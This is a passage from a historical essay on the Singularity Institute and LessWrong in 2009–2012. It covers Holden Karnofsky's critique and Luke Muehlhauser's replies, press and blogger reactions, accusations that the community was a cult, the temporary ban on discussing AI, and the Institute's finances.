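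- **Too much faith in theory.** It forgot how little confidence anyone should have in ideas that nobody has tested.

Some evidence supports the first two. In his remark to Baez about kittens, Yudkowsky attributed other people's lack of interest to their ignorance of psychology. A month after the critique, Muehlhauser was planning to recruit a team of people deeply committed to reducing AI risk. In August 2012 the programmer Aaron Swartz, posting on LessWrong as aaronsw, used the Institute as an example of too little self-scepticism. He complained that its FAQ dismissed a couple of objections to the Singularity in one hasty paragraph. One reader replied that an FAQ was no place to argue against your own conclusions, and another asked why not.

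Karnofsky also objected that the Institute wanted to build a Friendly AI, or develop a theory that would help others build one, but its main staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books. He considered the defence that making people more rational would eventually bring in more and better support. In that case, he wrote, it was even more important for the Institute to test whether its views really came from superior rationality, which it wasn't doing.

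### What the Institute conceded

Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, replied within hours and conceded a great deal. He said that since that autumn the Institute had gained a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and people who regularly checked its bank accounts. He said these changes meant only that it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". When he began there as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

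Yudkowsky commented that these improvements could not have happened without more money than in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of them had cost almost nothing and that the advice was all in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from the Institute had asked for their advice before. He wrote that the main barrier had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money.

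Yudkowsky explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. The money had allowed the Institute to last until it found Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser later added that he had a higher opinion of Yudkowsky's rationality after talking to him, because several apparent blunders now looked harder to foresee. Yudkowsky had also read that book in 2000, when he was founding the Institute. Reading good advice evidently wasn't enough, which raises doubts about the hope of improving people through essays.

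A commenter who had worked with several charities thought all this was normal, since many take years to discover the obvious. But that would make the Institute about average, and its supporters claimed it was better than that. Another commenter asked whether the staff, if they had ignored basic textbooks on running a charity, might also be ignoring the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

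In July, Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, went through the critique point by point. His answers to the complaints about the organisation were roughly these:

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| No clear replies to the main objections | Partly agreed, and said that clear replies take money and skilled people |
| Few impressive endorsements | Agreed, and said that the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get them |
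| Few tests of its own abilities | Agreed that tests mattered, but thought commercial products would be a distraction |
| Unfounded belief in its own rationality | Agreed that staff had often overestimated it, but still thought them more rational than most people |
| Too little time spent on AI | Disagreed, because the Institute had to build a movement first |
| The theft of $118,803, over a fifth of the 2009 budget | Agreed, and said that it had won judgments against two former employees and tightened its controls |

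Muehlhauser disputed the objections about AI, arguing that tools could be dangerous too and that making either kind of machine safe would require the same experts.

He defended the Institute's activities by arguing that research on Friendly AI needed at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until recently the Institute had neither, so it looked for them through LessWrong, the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. This is a coherent reason for not doing research yet, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's point about testing, because a movement can grow whether or not its founders are right.

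### Does rationality predict success?

The two men disagreed most sharply about whether unusual rationality should show in results. Muehlhauser, citing the psychologist Keith Stanovich, wrote that rationality predicts success only when other things are equal, and only weakly, at least at the levels anyone could then train people to reach. He suggested that inheriting a billion dollars or being born with an excellent work ethic would lead to success more reliably.

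Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on this. Suppose you start out thinking it 50% likely that a group is exceptionally rational, and then learn that it has no impressive achievements. If 60% of exceptionally rational groups have some, and 10% of ordinary groups do, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

If only 15% of exceptionally rational groups have any, it falls to

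(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 49%

and you have learned almost nothing. (These percentages are only illustrations.) Muehlhauser was defending something like the second case. But the defence is expensive. If exceptional rationality raises a group's chance of doing something impressive only from 10% to 15%, then teaching it is a poor way to prepare people for one of the hardest projects anyone has proposed.

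Karnofsky replied that rationality was a strong predictor of success among people as privileged as the Institute's supporters, who had enough money and a good education. Muehlhauser answered that the studies showing a weak effect had mostly looked at privileged Westerners, and wondered whether Karnofsky meant something different by rationality. He probably did, since the studies measured how well people avoid standard errors on paper, while Karnofsky was talking about how well they choose and carry out plans. One commenter drew much the same distinction, saying that few people's biggest problem is letting a wheel of fortune affect their guesses about Africa, and that Karnofsky's real strength was avoiding practical mistakes that LessWrong readers still made.

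Muehlhauser wrote that LessWrong readers seemed to be more rational than most people, and linked to results from a set of tests that included the Cognitive Reflection Test. Shane Frederick introduced this test in 2005, and it measures whether people stop to check an answer that feels right. In the best known of its three questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

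A reader objected that doing well on this test was like passing a multiple-choice driving test without ever having driven, and said that someone should first show that training for such tests improves people's lives. Muehlhauser replied that the readers had taken several other tests, hadn't trained for any of them, and had done better than every other group he knew of. He thought this supported only a "weak, qualified claim", and that seems right. The scores suggest that LessWrong attracted careful thinkers or made its readers more careful, but they are very little evidence of whether the Institute's staff could carry out a difficult project.

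Muehlhauser also offered a version of Karnofsky's argument that doesn't depend on what "rationality" means. In this version, the staff had not accumulated wealth and power, so they probably lacked something that success requires, such as a strong work ethic, and would probably fail at something extremely ambitious. A reader replied that this was his real reason for not donating. Muehlhauser's point about weak predictors doesn't rebut this version of the argument.

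Muehlhauser had met several objections by describing the Institute's mission broadly, as reducing the risks of AI in whatever way worked best. Karnofsky replied that he thought this raised the standard of proof. Donors can compare a group that promises a specific piece of theory with its rivals and see whether it delivers, but they must judge a group that promises to do whatever is useful mostly by the quality of its people. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit, but didn't think they were enough evidence of that quality. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked him to describe an organisation that would be good enough, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money for it. Without an answer, donors could wait indefinitely.

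Many readers took the critique well. Somebody reposted the half of it about the organisation as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, and the first response was "Harsh but true." Another reader said people on the site had long been making these points, so the post probably hadn't changed many minds. A third replied that it had changed his mind. He read LessWrong more for the psychology and philosophy than for AI, and had often heard there that the Institute was a good place to donate.

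### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later, Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) described how his views had changed. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, published it. The account is his own recollection, though it fits the earlier documents well.

Karnofsky recalled that in 2012 he had taken the lack of expert support as the most important evidence about the Institute. He assumed that some group of specialists must understand a subject that important, and that they stayed silent because they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues had mostly not thought about the question. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* seemed to him to make much the same arguments as the Institute, only more clearly. He had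 expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. But at least one leading researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed with its central concern, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unconvincing. He didn't see any AI researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents.

By early 2015 he thought that the risk was real and that no established field had the expertise he had been looking for. He now considered the community's early attention to AI an insight and an accomplishment, the kind of result he had asked for in 2011. He also no longer thought he should try to become more like people with impressive careers, who were often too busy to think hard about such questions.

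The change gave less support to the Institute's claims about rationality. Karnofsky praised some individuals' reasoning, especially Carl Shulman's, and said that the Institute had improved its operations and dealt with some of his criticisms since 2012. He didn't say that it had been right to claim superior rationality in 2012.

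## What journalists, scientists and online critics made of it

Few of the journalists who came across the Singularity Institute seem to have read most of the Sequences, as Holden Karnofsky had before he criticised the people behind them. Before 2010 they rarely wrote about the Institute, and when they did, it was usually because of the Singularity, the predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence. As late as July 2012, a LessWrong reader wrote that, as far as they knew, the site hadn't had much media coverage.

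The outsiders who noticed the emphasis on rationality were mostly bloggers and scientists already arguing about the same subjects online. Some thought it was the best part of the project. Others thought it was a distraction from real problems, or a respectable cover for a strange belief, and some used the word "cult".

### Reporters looking for Ray Kurzweil

Most of the reporters came for the annual Singularity Summit. More than 800 people attended the October 2009 summit in New York, and a weekend ticket cost $498. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) began with the famous speakers, including Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2029, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had given the Institute more than $100,000. Splice Today's *The Future Will be Binary* (2009) called the audience a "happy band of technophiles". A writer for The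 New Atlantis, a journal sceptical of such ideas, watched a panel where Yudkowsky said with a shrug that once he realised there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world".

In 2010 the New York Times ran a long article on the Singularity on the front page of its business section. The New Atlantis criticized the article as credulous and too narrowly focused on Kurzweil and his Singularity University. That August, the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) did profile Yudkowsky briefly, describing him as a "bearded, convivial prodigy" who spoke in very formal sentences. But it wrongly credited Tyler Emerson, who ran the Institute later, as its co-founder instead of Brian and Sabine Atkins.

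The science journalist John Horgan talked to Yudkowsky in 2008 on Bloggingheads, a website that recorded video conversations. Horgan recalled years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that it "didn't go well" because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil's.

This mistake made the interest in rationality hard to understand. Kurzweil expected steady progress in computing to bring wonderful things roughly on schedule, and people who believe that don't need much training in how to think. Yudkowsky told Horgan in the later interview that nobody could predict the date of AI from a graph of computing power, and that the outcome would be bad unless people did difficult work that they might have little incentive to do. If he was right, how well those people reasoned mattered a great deal.

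Yudkowsky's other Bloggingheads conversation that year, with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, was also mostly about machines. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog post recommending the video, lists topics such as whether people are machines, what is wrong with IQ tests, and Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office. By the 2012 Summit, the organisers had put rationality on the main stage. A news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted begins with Julia Galef, the president of CFAR, addressing hundreds of engineers and financial analysts in front of a giant still from *Blade Runner*.

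### People who liked the lessons

Economists noticed early, probably because Robin Hanson was one of them and they already argued about whether people are rational. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan seems to have first quoted Yudkowsky on 28 March 2007, four months after Overcoming Bias began. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, he titled the post "Here is Wisdom".

By 2013, Caplan had been reading the blogs for six years and still did not accept the argument about AI. When the Institute published the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as a book that year, he wrote on Econlib that he was surprised Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. People can imagine someone so smart that he keeps making himself smarter, he wrote, but observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. He wrote this after the period covered here, but nothing suggests he had been more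 sympathetic before.

In July 2011 another economist, James Miller, told readers of Business Insider that they could learn to become more rational, and used LessWrong as his source. He later disclosed that he had given money to the Institute, so he was less of an outsider.

John Baez made the best case for this reading in his 2011 interview with Yudkowsky. He said it was "especially hard to argue against studying rationality", because even people who doubt that computers will ever get smarter will usually admit that people might, and better thinking would help with almost every problem. He expected people to respond much worse to the AI project. He said many of his readers would happily agree that intelligent life should survive and thrive, but would recoil when told that self-improving AI was the best way to achieve this.

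Baez still wanted to know what rationality consisted of. He suspected that a useful book would have to be long, because people have dozens of biases and "apply Bayes' rule" is not enough advice for overcoming them. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He said that a few formulas describe what an ideal reasoner does, but human errors are so varied that people have to correct them one at a time.

When Baez asked for the key principles, Yudkowsky chose the difference between rationality and rationalisation. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and both carry signs that give imperfect clues. You could write down all the clues, weigh them, and conclude at the bottom of the page that there is a 37% chance the diamond is in box A. Or the owner of box A could hire a clever salesman, who starts by writing at the bottom of the page that the diamond is in box A, then fills the space above with arguments.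 The salesman's arguments may be good, but they can't make his conclusion more likely to be true, because he chose it before he looked for them.

The example is good but awkward for the Institute. Yudkowsky had told Baez that he taught the basics so that people could see why the appealing option was wrong, and a teacher who already knows what students should conclude runs some risk of becoming a salesman for that conclusion.

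Baez liked that people who worried about the Singularity cared about the future and expected it to be very different from the present. But it distressed him that they, like environmentalists and other groups, did most of their serious thinking among people who agreed with them. He thought each group could easily see the others' mental errors but not its own, and ended up more confident than an outsider would find reasonable. He proposed more conversation between groups, which was why he did the interview. This is close to Hanson's view that other people can correct your biases better than you can.

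### Horgan and the charge of escapism

Horgan considered the Singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy that distracted people from climate change, war and inequality. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American in 2010, he called the New York Times article an "enormous puff piece" on Kurzweil and the Singularity "cult", noting that "cult" was his own word. He also used the phrase "rapture of the geeks", a joke likening the Singularity to the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven.

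The AI-risk story does resemble religious ones, with an approaching end of the world, a small group who know about it, and a choice between paradise and destruction. People have told such stories for thousands of years and have been wrong each time, which is some reason to distrust a new one. Careful reasoning doesn't remove this suspicion, since theologians have also reasoned carefully.

One of Yudkowsky's readers thought Horgan was a sloppy thinker but had still got the better of Yudkowsky in their 2008 conversation, if the point was to make AI research look credible or not. The reader warned that the charge of apocalyptic religion would come up again and was devastating "in its own somewhat illogical way". A later interviewer did raise it, and Yudkowsky replied that the idea doesn't actually sound like a religion. He said that listeners recognise part of a familiar pattern and their brains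 fill in the rest.

He gave Horgan a fuller answer in their later interview, which was that you can't forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whatever is true about computers, so finding an escapist tells you very little. He offered a way to think about the facts instead. Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount, and this makes it able to find a further improvement k times as large, and so on. If k is one half, the improvements get smaller and smaller, and all of them together add up to only twice the first one:

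1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

If k is 1.5, each improvement is 1.5 times as large as the one before, and the eleventh is about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as large as the first. Whether k is above or below one, and for how long, depends on facts about algorithms, not on a believer's wish for eternal life.

Yudkowsky had set this rule for his own readers in 2006, when he told them to deal with the facts before discussing anyone's psychology. It is a good answer to the charge of escapism, but it answers the charge of distraction only if the danger is likely enough to deserve the attention. Most of Horgan's readers could not estimate k, so they had to decide whom to trust, and for that the resemblance to religion was one of the few things they could judge for themselves.

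### Goertzel asks for the argument

Ben Goertzel knew far more about the Institute than Horgan did. He was trying to build a general AI, and in 2008 the Institute and his company, Novamente, had paid to start his open-source project, OpenCog. For a while he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, although the only research he directed there was OpenCog. In October 2010, while still an adviser, he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, also published it.

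He gave the name "the Scary Idea" to the belief that anyone who builds an advanced AI without first proving it safe will probably end the human race. He agreed that AI could wipe people out, but he objected to "probably". He wrote that although an intense interest in rationalism was a hallmark of the Institute's community, "I have not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the belief. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he asked readers to send him a link if he had missed something.

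He therefore put the argument together himself, out of four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it will quite probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
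4. Unless someone has designed it to be provably friendly, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted the claims, but he found only the first reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values seemed fairly robust to him, even though they had changed a great deal over history, and he expected AI to approach human level gradually enough for people to learn from it. He wanted to build simple AIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and develop a theory of their ethics by studying how they behaved. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe, because a proof applies to an idealised computer and "friendly" is hard to define. He was more worried about nasty people misusing early AIs.

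Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument seems fair. By 2010 Yudkowsky had written hundreds of essays, yet a critic who knew the field still had to assemble the case himself. Yudkowsky didn't give Baez the sketch with Gandhi and the pill until the following year. But Goertzel's position was less reassuring than his title suggests. He couldn't confidently estimate how likely a sudden takeoff was or how one would turn out, and his plan depended on the early AIs being harmless enough to study. If there is even a modest chance that all four claims are true, someone should check them before those AIs are built.

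Goertzel wrote the essay partly because of how the Institute's sympathisers had behaved. After he blogged about OpenCog, they left many comments hoping the project would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety meant "you're committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied that by the same logic, anyone who delayed a beneficial AI was killing his grandmother. He thought this commenter probably had no direct connection with the Institute, but said there were a bunch of others.

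The Institute eventually replied. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with a list of points the two agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course, and then turns to their differences.

Aaron Swartz raised a related complaint from inside LessWrong in August 2012, in a post called "Self-skepticism: the first principle of rationality". He described how the Institute's FAQ brushed objections aside, then asked whether this was more like a serious scientist or more like Uri Geller, the spoon-bending psychic. Some readers were furious. One accused him of deciding first that the Institute was bad and then looking for a general principle to justify the accusation, which is the salesman's mistake with the boxes. Swartz answered that he would gladly use another example if it upset people less, then thought of one and rewrote the post. Months later his accuser called this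 a rare example of someone improving a post in response to feedback, but stood by the attack on the original version.

### A respectable front

On 25 July 2012, the New York Observer published Nitasha Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", a report on LessWrong's New York group. Tiku thought the group's futurism was better suited to a cinema than to a graduate seminar. But she added that the fact that members called themselves rationalists "makes it a lot harder to dismiss them as a 'doomsday cult'". Few outsiders had said so directly how they thought the emphasis on rationality helped the group.

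Contributors to RationalWiki, a website that debunks pseudoscience, made the charge more fully in their article *LessWrong*. By 2021 they had written that LessWrong was essentially a transhumanist community that emphasised rationality "in order to attract those who might otherwise be skeptical of apocalyptic AI". They had rewritten the article many times since starting it on 4 May 2010, so this can't be taken as their view in 2010. They wrote that the good parts of the essays were not original and the original parts were not good. They thought readers who wanted the psychology could get it from Kahneman's own book, without the material on AI.

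The charge that LessWrong was a front has some merit. When the site opened, its rules banned any mention of AI, so a newcomer in March 2009 could have read it for weeks without learning what its founder, Yudkowsky, cared about most. But the ban was temporary, and that same month he told readers that he had turned to creating rationalists after years of getting nowhere with his cause. He would have had little reason to tell them this if the site were meant to hide his motives. RationalWiki's editors themselves rejected the idea that the essays were a trick, and argued that the writers' odd interests didn't make good explanations of psychology any less useful.

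The Australian novelist Greg Egan made fun of the same thing in *Zendegi* (2010). His character Nate Caplan announces that he has an IQ of 160 and runs Overpowering Falsehood, "the number one site for rational thinking about the future". The Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project persuades a billionaire to leave it his fortune in the hope that a godlike machine will make him immortal. The billionaire dies disappointed, and the project spends $5 billion and produces "nothing but padded salaries and empty verbiage".

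The real Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, a ten-thousandth of the sum in Egan's satire, so he was not describing its actual finances. The satire works because the donor is attracted to people who advertise how well they think, and has no way to find out whether he is getting anything for his money. Karnofsky made a similar complaint two years later, with more sympathy and better evidence.

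Readers who discussed Tiku's report in *Article about LW* disagreed about whether it was hostile. Some called it a tabloid piece about a private party, by a reporter who hadn't told the guests what she was doing. Others found it surprisingly kind, and one was pleased that the press had described the community as "risqué" rather than "nutjob". Members from Toronto, London and Edinburgh didn't recognise their own groups in it. Someone who knew the community in Berkeley thought it was roughly what a tabloid would write about the people there.

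Yudkowsky wrote to members of the New York group in 2011 that after visiting them he had realised how important it was to have fun, because it would make more people want to join. Michael Vassar worried that they might lose track of the rationality, and that people would wonder what it offered that a paleo diet didn't.

The most serious argument in the thread was about public relations. Tiku had written about members' love lives, and Yudkowsky had mentioned his open relationships in a note to readers of his Harry Potter novel. One reader donated to the Institute despite such disclosures. Another argued that anyone who believed donations would help save everyone's life would avoid saying things that put donors off, so the Institute was either irrational or didn't believe its own claims. Others preferred a leader who didn't tailor everything he said to avoid offending useful people, and one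 of them added that a cult leader would have kept his relationships secret.

### The cult charge and its answers

Yudkowsky was writing about cults before LessWrong existed. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" (December 2007), he argued that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, will drift towards cultish behaviour unless it keeps working against the drift. In "You're Calling *Who* A Cult Leader?" (March 2009), he admitted that being accused of leading a cult had worried him more before he saw people on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, say the same things in the same tone about its owner, the investor Paul Graham. He suspected that people who prided themselves on not conforming got nervous whenever they saw others admire someone.

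If people say this about harmless groups too, then their saying it about LessWrong is weak evidence that the group is harmful. But the first essay also implies that the group's good intentions are no defence, and that somebody should keep checking.

By 2012 the charge was common enough to show up in search engines. In *Cult impressions of Less Wrong/SI*, probably written early that year, John Maxwell pointed out that Google was offering to complete "less wrong c" as "less wrong cult". He hadn't seen anyone seriously argue for it, but he thought the site gave newcomers that impression. Its About page told them that some people considered the Sequences the most important work they had ever read, and another page warned that without certain essays little else on the site would make sense. He proposed rewriting both. (Some members had started to write "phyg" instead, which is "cult" with each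 letter moved 13 places along the alphabet, so that search engines wouldn't connect the words.)

One reader, sick of the subject, complained that Yudkowsky had written a whole series on how good ideas turn into cults so that people could keep that from happening, but the public had noticed only that he kept talking about cults.

In July 2010, a leading contributor called Roko suggested that a future Friendly AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't done all they could to bring it about, because people would die each day it was delayed. Yudkowsky insulted him, wrote that such posts might give a superintelligence a motive for blackmail, deleted the whole discussion and banned the subject for about five years. He later said he hadn't believed the argument but had worried that readers might obsess over it and that another version might work. Roko deleted his posts and left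 the site, and critics gained an example of censorship. "Roko's basilisk" became famous only later. In 2014 Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and in 2018 a joke about it brought together Elon Musk and the singer Grimes. RationalWiki's article was already 11 weeks old when Roko wrote his post, so the affair can't have started the criticism.

There was also good evidence against the charge that the community was a cult. RationalWiki's editors reported that the most popular post ever on LessWrong was Karnofsky's attack on the Institute, and people in a cult don't usually vote for the best criticism of their leaders. The editors also wrote that it was not uncommon to see someone there change their mind when they met a good argument.

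A reader called cousin_it was worried to see more and more people on LessWrong who thought they had a moral duty to sacrifice their lives to building Friendly AI. He thought a teacher of rationality should help people achieve the goals they already had, and should be especially careful not to supply new ones if the student was young or confused about what they wanted.

He pointed out that self-interest could hardly explain such devotion. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and a lifetime of work would cut it to 9.99%. A selfish person would give up everything to improve their chance of survival by 1 in 10,000, and few would accept. Someone who cared equally about all seven billion people alive would count the same change as 700,000 lives. So whether the work looks worthwhile depends heavily on how altruistic you are, and lessons in probability don't obviously change that.

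Wei Dai answered that it is hard to teach people without changing what they want, because people want the respect of those around them. He had once spent about a week at the Institute's house for a decision theory workshop, and found his values shifting just from talking to people more altruistic than he was. Most of the effect wore off after he left. He asked why the Institute should feel bad about influencing people's values in this way. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, thought that people often act on urges and don't know their goals very well, so correcting their mistakes can change what they pursue without anyone choosing the new goals for them.

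Nesov may be right, but a teacher who was only recruiting could say the same thing. Cousin_it therefore suggested looking at the results. If LessWrong made few people more successful in ordinary life but persuaded many to work for Friendly AI, he wrote, that would be reason to suspect that it was "not really teaching rationality, but rather something else".

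## Was rationality an aim in itself or a way to recruit for AI risk?

Cousin_it suspected that what LessWrong called teaching was actually recruitment. Yudkowsky had said in 2009 that the teaching would serve many causes, and in 2011 that it was a detour on the way to AI, so his stated reasons don't settle the question.

If the Singularity Institute's staff valued rationality for its own sake, they would have kept teaching it even if it had brought nobody to work on AI. Nobody tested this at the time, but there is indirect evidence in the rules the staff made, their spending, their requests for donations, and one staff member's later account of what she was doing.

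### The ban on AI

On 9 February 2009, about two weeks before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias that, at his own request, the new site would ban discussion of Friendly AI and anything close to it for its first two months. In the post, *And say no more of it*, he admitted that he had written too much about the Singularity in recent months, because ideas he had been holding in for years were coming out. He apologised to readers who had no interest in them.

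The ban covered the Singularity and artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can think about as wide a range of things as a person can. It ran until the end of April, according to the LessWrong wiki's *Topic that must not be named*. Readers began writing "The Topics that Must Not be Named", and sometimes "The Institute that Must Not be Named". Ordinary members could not publish posts until 5 March, so the ban applied to their posts for only eight weeks. They still took it seriously, and when somebody listed his unusual opinions about AI, another reader told him that such topics had to wait until May.

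Yudkowsky gave several reasons. He wanted to restore the blog's balance, and he feared that a site for a general audience would shrink to the few people who shared his main interest. He also thought that some subjects drive people crazy even when there is truth behind them. His main example was quantum mechanics, but he also included artificial intelligence.

Yudkowsky had also noticed that the idea of Friendly AI made people less enthusiastic about the jobs that might lead to it. Before anyone can switch on a Friendly AI, theorists have to work out the theory, and they need steady funding and a deep understanding of how minds work. This requires a large enough movement, which may need people to hand out flyers. Logically, someone who thinks flyers will make people more rational and might also help with AI has more reason to hand them out than someone who believes only the first part. But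 Yudkowsky found that flyers seemed trivial compared with Friendly AI.

He wrote that if he had always been working for rationality alone, supporters could have done many things themselves, such as writing to newspapers, starting a magazine, or trying to get the psychology of bias taught in classrooms. Outsiders could do hardly anything to help with AI research.

Yudkowsky was open about wanting recruits. One of his "many ulterior motives" was to produce people who can "shut up and multiply" (LessWrong's slang for doing the calculation and accepting the answer) and then try to recruit some of them. He thought this would work only if he cared about the community for its own sake and was willing to leave some of its members alone. He said that had there been no problem of Friendly AI, he would probably have given more or less his entire life to rationality, and would have got much further with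 it.

One reader replied that this was impossible because you can only maximise one thing. If you choose what to write partly to win recruits, the reader argued, you will sometimes write a worse post about rationality. Yudkowsky's answer was short and technical, but he seems to have meant that real people, unlike ideal reasoners, can get less of something by pursuing it directly.

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a blog about AI attracts 1,000 readers, of whom 3% go on to help the Institute, and a blog about rationality attracts 10,000, of whom 1% do:

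1,000 × 0.03 = 30 recruits

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 recruits

You can't tell from the ban alone whether Yudkowsky wanted only recruits or only better reasoning. Either aim would be a reason to write about rationality, and to keep AI off the site if it drove readers away.

Yudkowsky had also just told readers that he didn't think rationality worked well as an end in itself. In a post of 7 February, which MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect* reintroduced to later readers, he wrote that he was motivated by the hope of a future much better than the present. He believed that people become rational only when they care more about something else than about their usual way of thinking, since otherwise they have no reason to give it up. He saw Friendly AI as the hardest part of rationality, because anyone who wants to build a mind has to understand reasoning well enough to write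 it down. On that view, the essays on Bayes' theorem were partly an introduction to AI research, whoever read them.

### After the ban

AI came back as a topic on the site in May, but not in the site's public description. A later version of *About Less Wrong*, which Yudkowsky first posted in 2009, no longer has a notice about banned topics, so it dates from after April. It links to 15 sample posts, none mainly about AI. It credits Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute but doesn't mention the Singularity Institute.

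During the ban, Anna Salamon had suggested a sister site on the same software for discussing AI. One reader liked the idea because it would let the rationality community stay separate even after May. (The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is roughly such a site, though its posts appear on LessWrong too.)

A later commenter on *And say no more of it* also wanted a separation. He thought "refining the art of human rationality" was a superb mission and that LessWrong should stick to it, and he had told Salamon so at a meetup in London. He didn't mind posts about the Institute, which he treated like the donation banners on Wikipedia.

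Somebody answered that it might be better to bring in other causes, and asked why none had come. Yudkowsky had said repeatedly that they would be welcome, and many readers had other interests. But the Singularity Institute was still the only organised cause on the site, and so the only member of the alliance he had proposed in March 2009. When readers decided to support something, they usually heard about only one option. This doesn't prove that Yudkowsky made the offer in bad faith, since the Institute had staff on LessWrong every day and a campaign to legalise marijuana, for example, did not.

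### The fellows and the money

Salamon advertised in December 2009 for visiting fellows, who came to live and work with the Institute's staff for a few months. In a February 2011 interview, the staff told Karnofsky that the programme had served many purposes but was mostly a way to have interesting people around. Everyone in the house got room and board, and three people, including Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, also received $1,500 a month.

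The staff also gave him a rough account of the Institute's finances, and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, later emailed an exact figure for 2009:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross receipts in 2009 | $631,794 |
| Income over the year before the interview | $500,000 to $700,000 |
| Peter Thiel's share of that income | $250,000 |
| Total spending | about $500,000 a year |
| Fellows programme | about $15,000 a month |
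| Yudkowsky's salary | $80,000 |
| Vassar's salary | $60,000 |
| Willey's salary | about $50,000 |
| Salamon's salary | $36,000 |

At that rate, the fellows cost about $180,000 a year, over a third of the Institute's spending. The staff said the programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations", which would mean the fellows gave or brought in nearly $15,000 for each month it ran.

That was partly recruitment. Donations alone don't show that recruitment was the aim, since universities also get money from former students and few people conclude that they teach in order to collect it. Stronger evidence is that the staff cited donations as a measure of success but, at least in Karnofsky's notes, gave no measure of whether the fellows had become better at reasoning.

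The staff sorted their work into four broad categories. The first three were theory, publishing in academic journals to gain prestige, and what the notes call "evangelism", which meant getting more people interested and preparing to build a Friendly AI team. The fourth was Michael Vassar's wish to organise good thinkers to solve problems other than AI. Rationality had no category of its own, and Yudkowsky's two books on it presumably counted as evangelism.

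Vassar's category is the best evidence in the interview for a broader aim. Murray added in a comment that the proposed Persistent Problems Group would run its own experiments as well as review research, and that promising young scientists would work there full time without having to teach or apply for grants. That plan makes little sense if the only aim was to find AI researchers. But the group had no funding, and the staff weren't sure it would belong to the Institute even if it got some.

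Thiel supplied 36% to 50% of the year's income, and he was paying for work on AI. The other well-known donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the staff, he spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, and began donating after he failed to find one.

Donors who gave for the sake of AI were therefore paying Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote books about rationality. The staff had to be able to explain this as a way of helping with AI, whatever they privately enjoyed or believed. The Institute's accounts are therefore much better evidence of what its donors wanted than of what motivated its staff. The salaries are no better as a guide to motive. Salamon could surely have earned more than $36,000 elsewhere, so she must have cared a good deal about something, but her salary doesn't show whether that was AI or clear thinking.

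The fellows programme, in its form at the time, was due to end in March 2011. Murray's next project was the Rationality Bootcamp, from early June to mid-August. He would again be housing similar young people, but this time the official purpose was to teach them rationality.

### What the Institute told its donors

In the summer of 2011, the Singularity Institute asked the public for $125,000, and a group of donors promised to match every dollar. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists seven things the staff had done since the beginning of 2010. One was a "wildly successful Rationality Minicamp". The others were about conferences, research papers, new advisers and associates, and help for the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on the Singularity.

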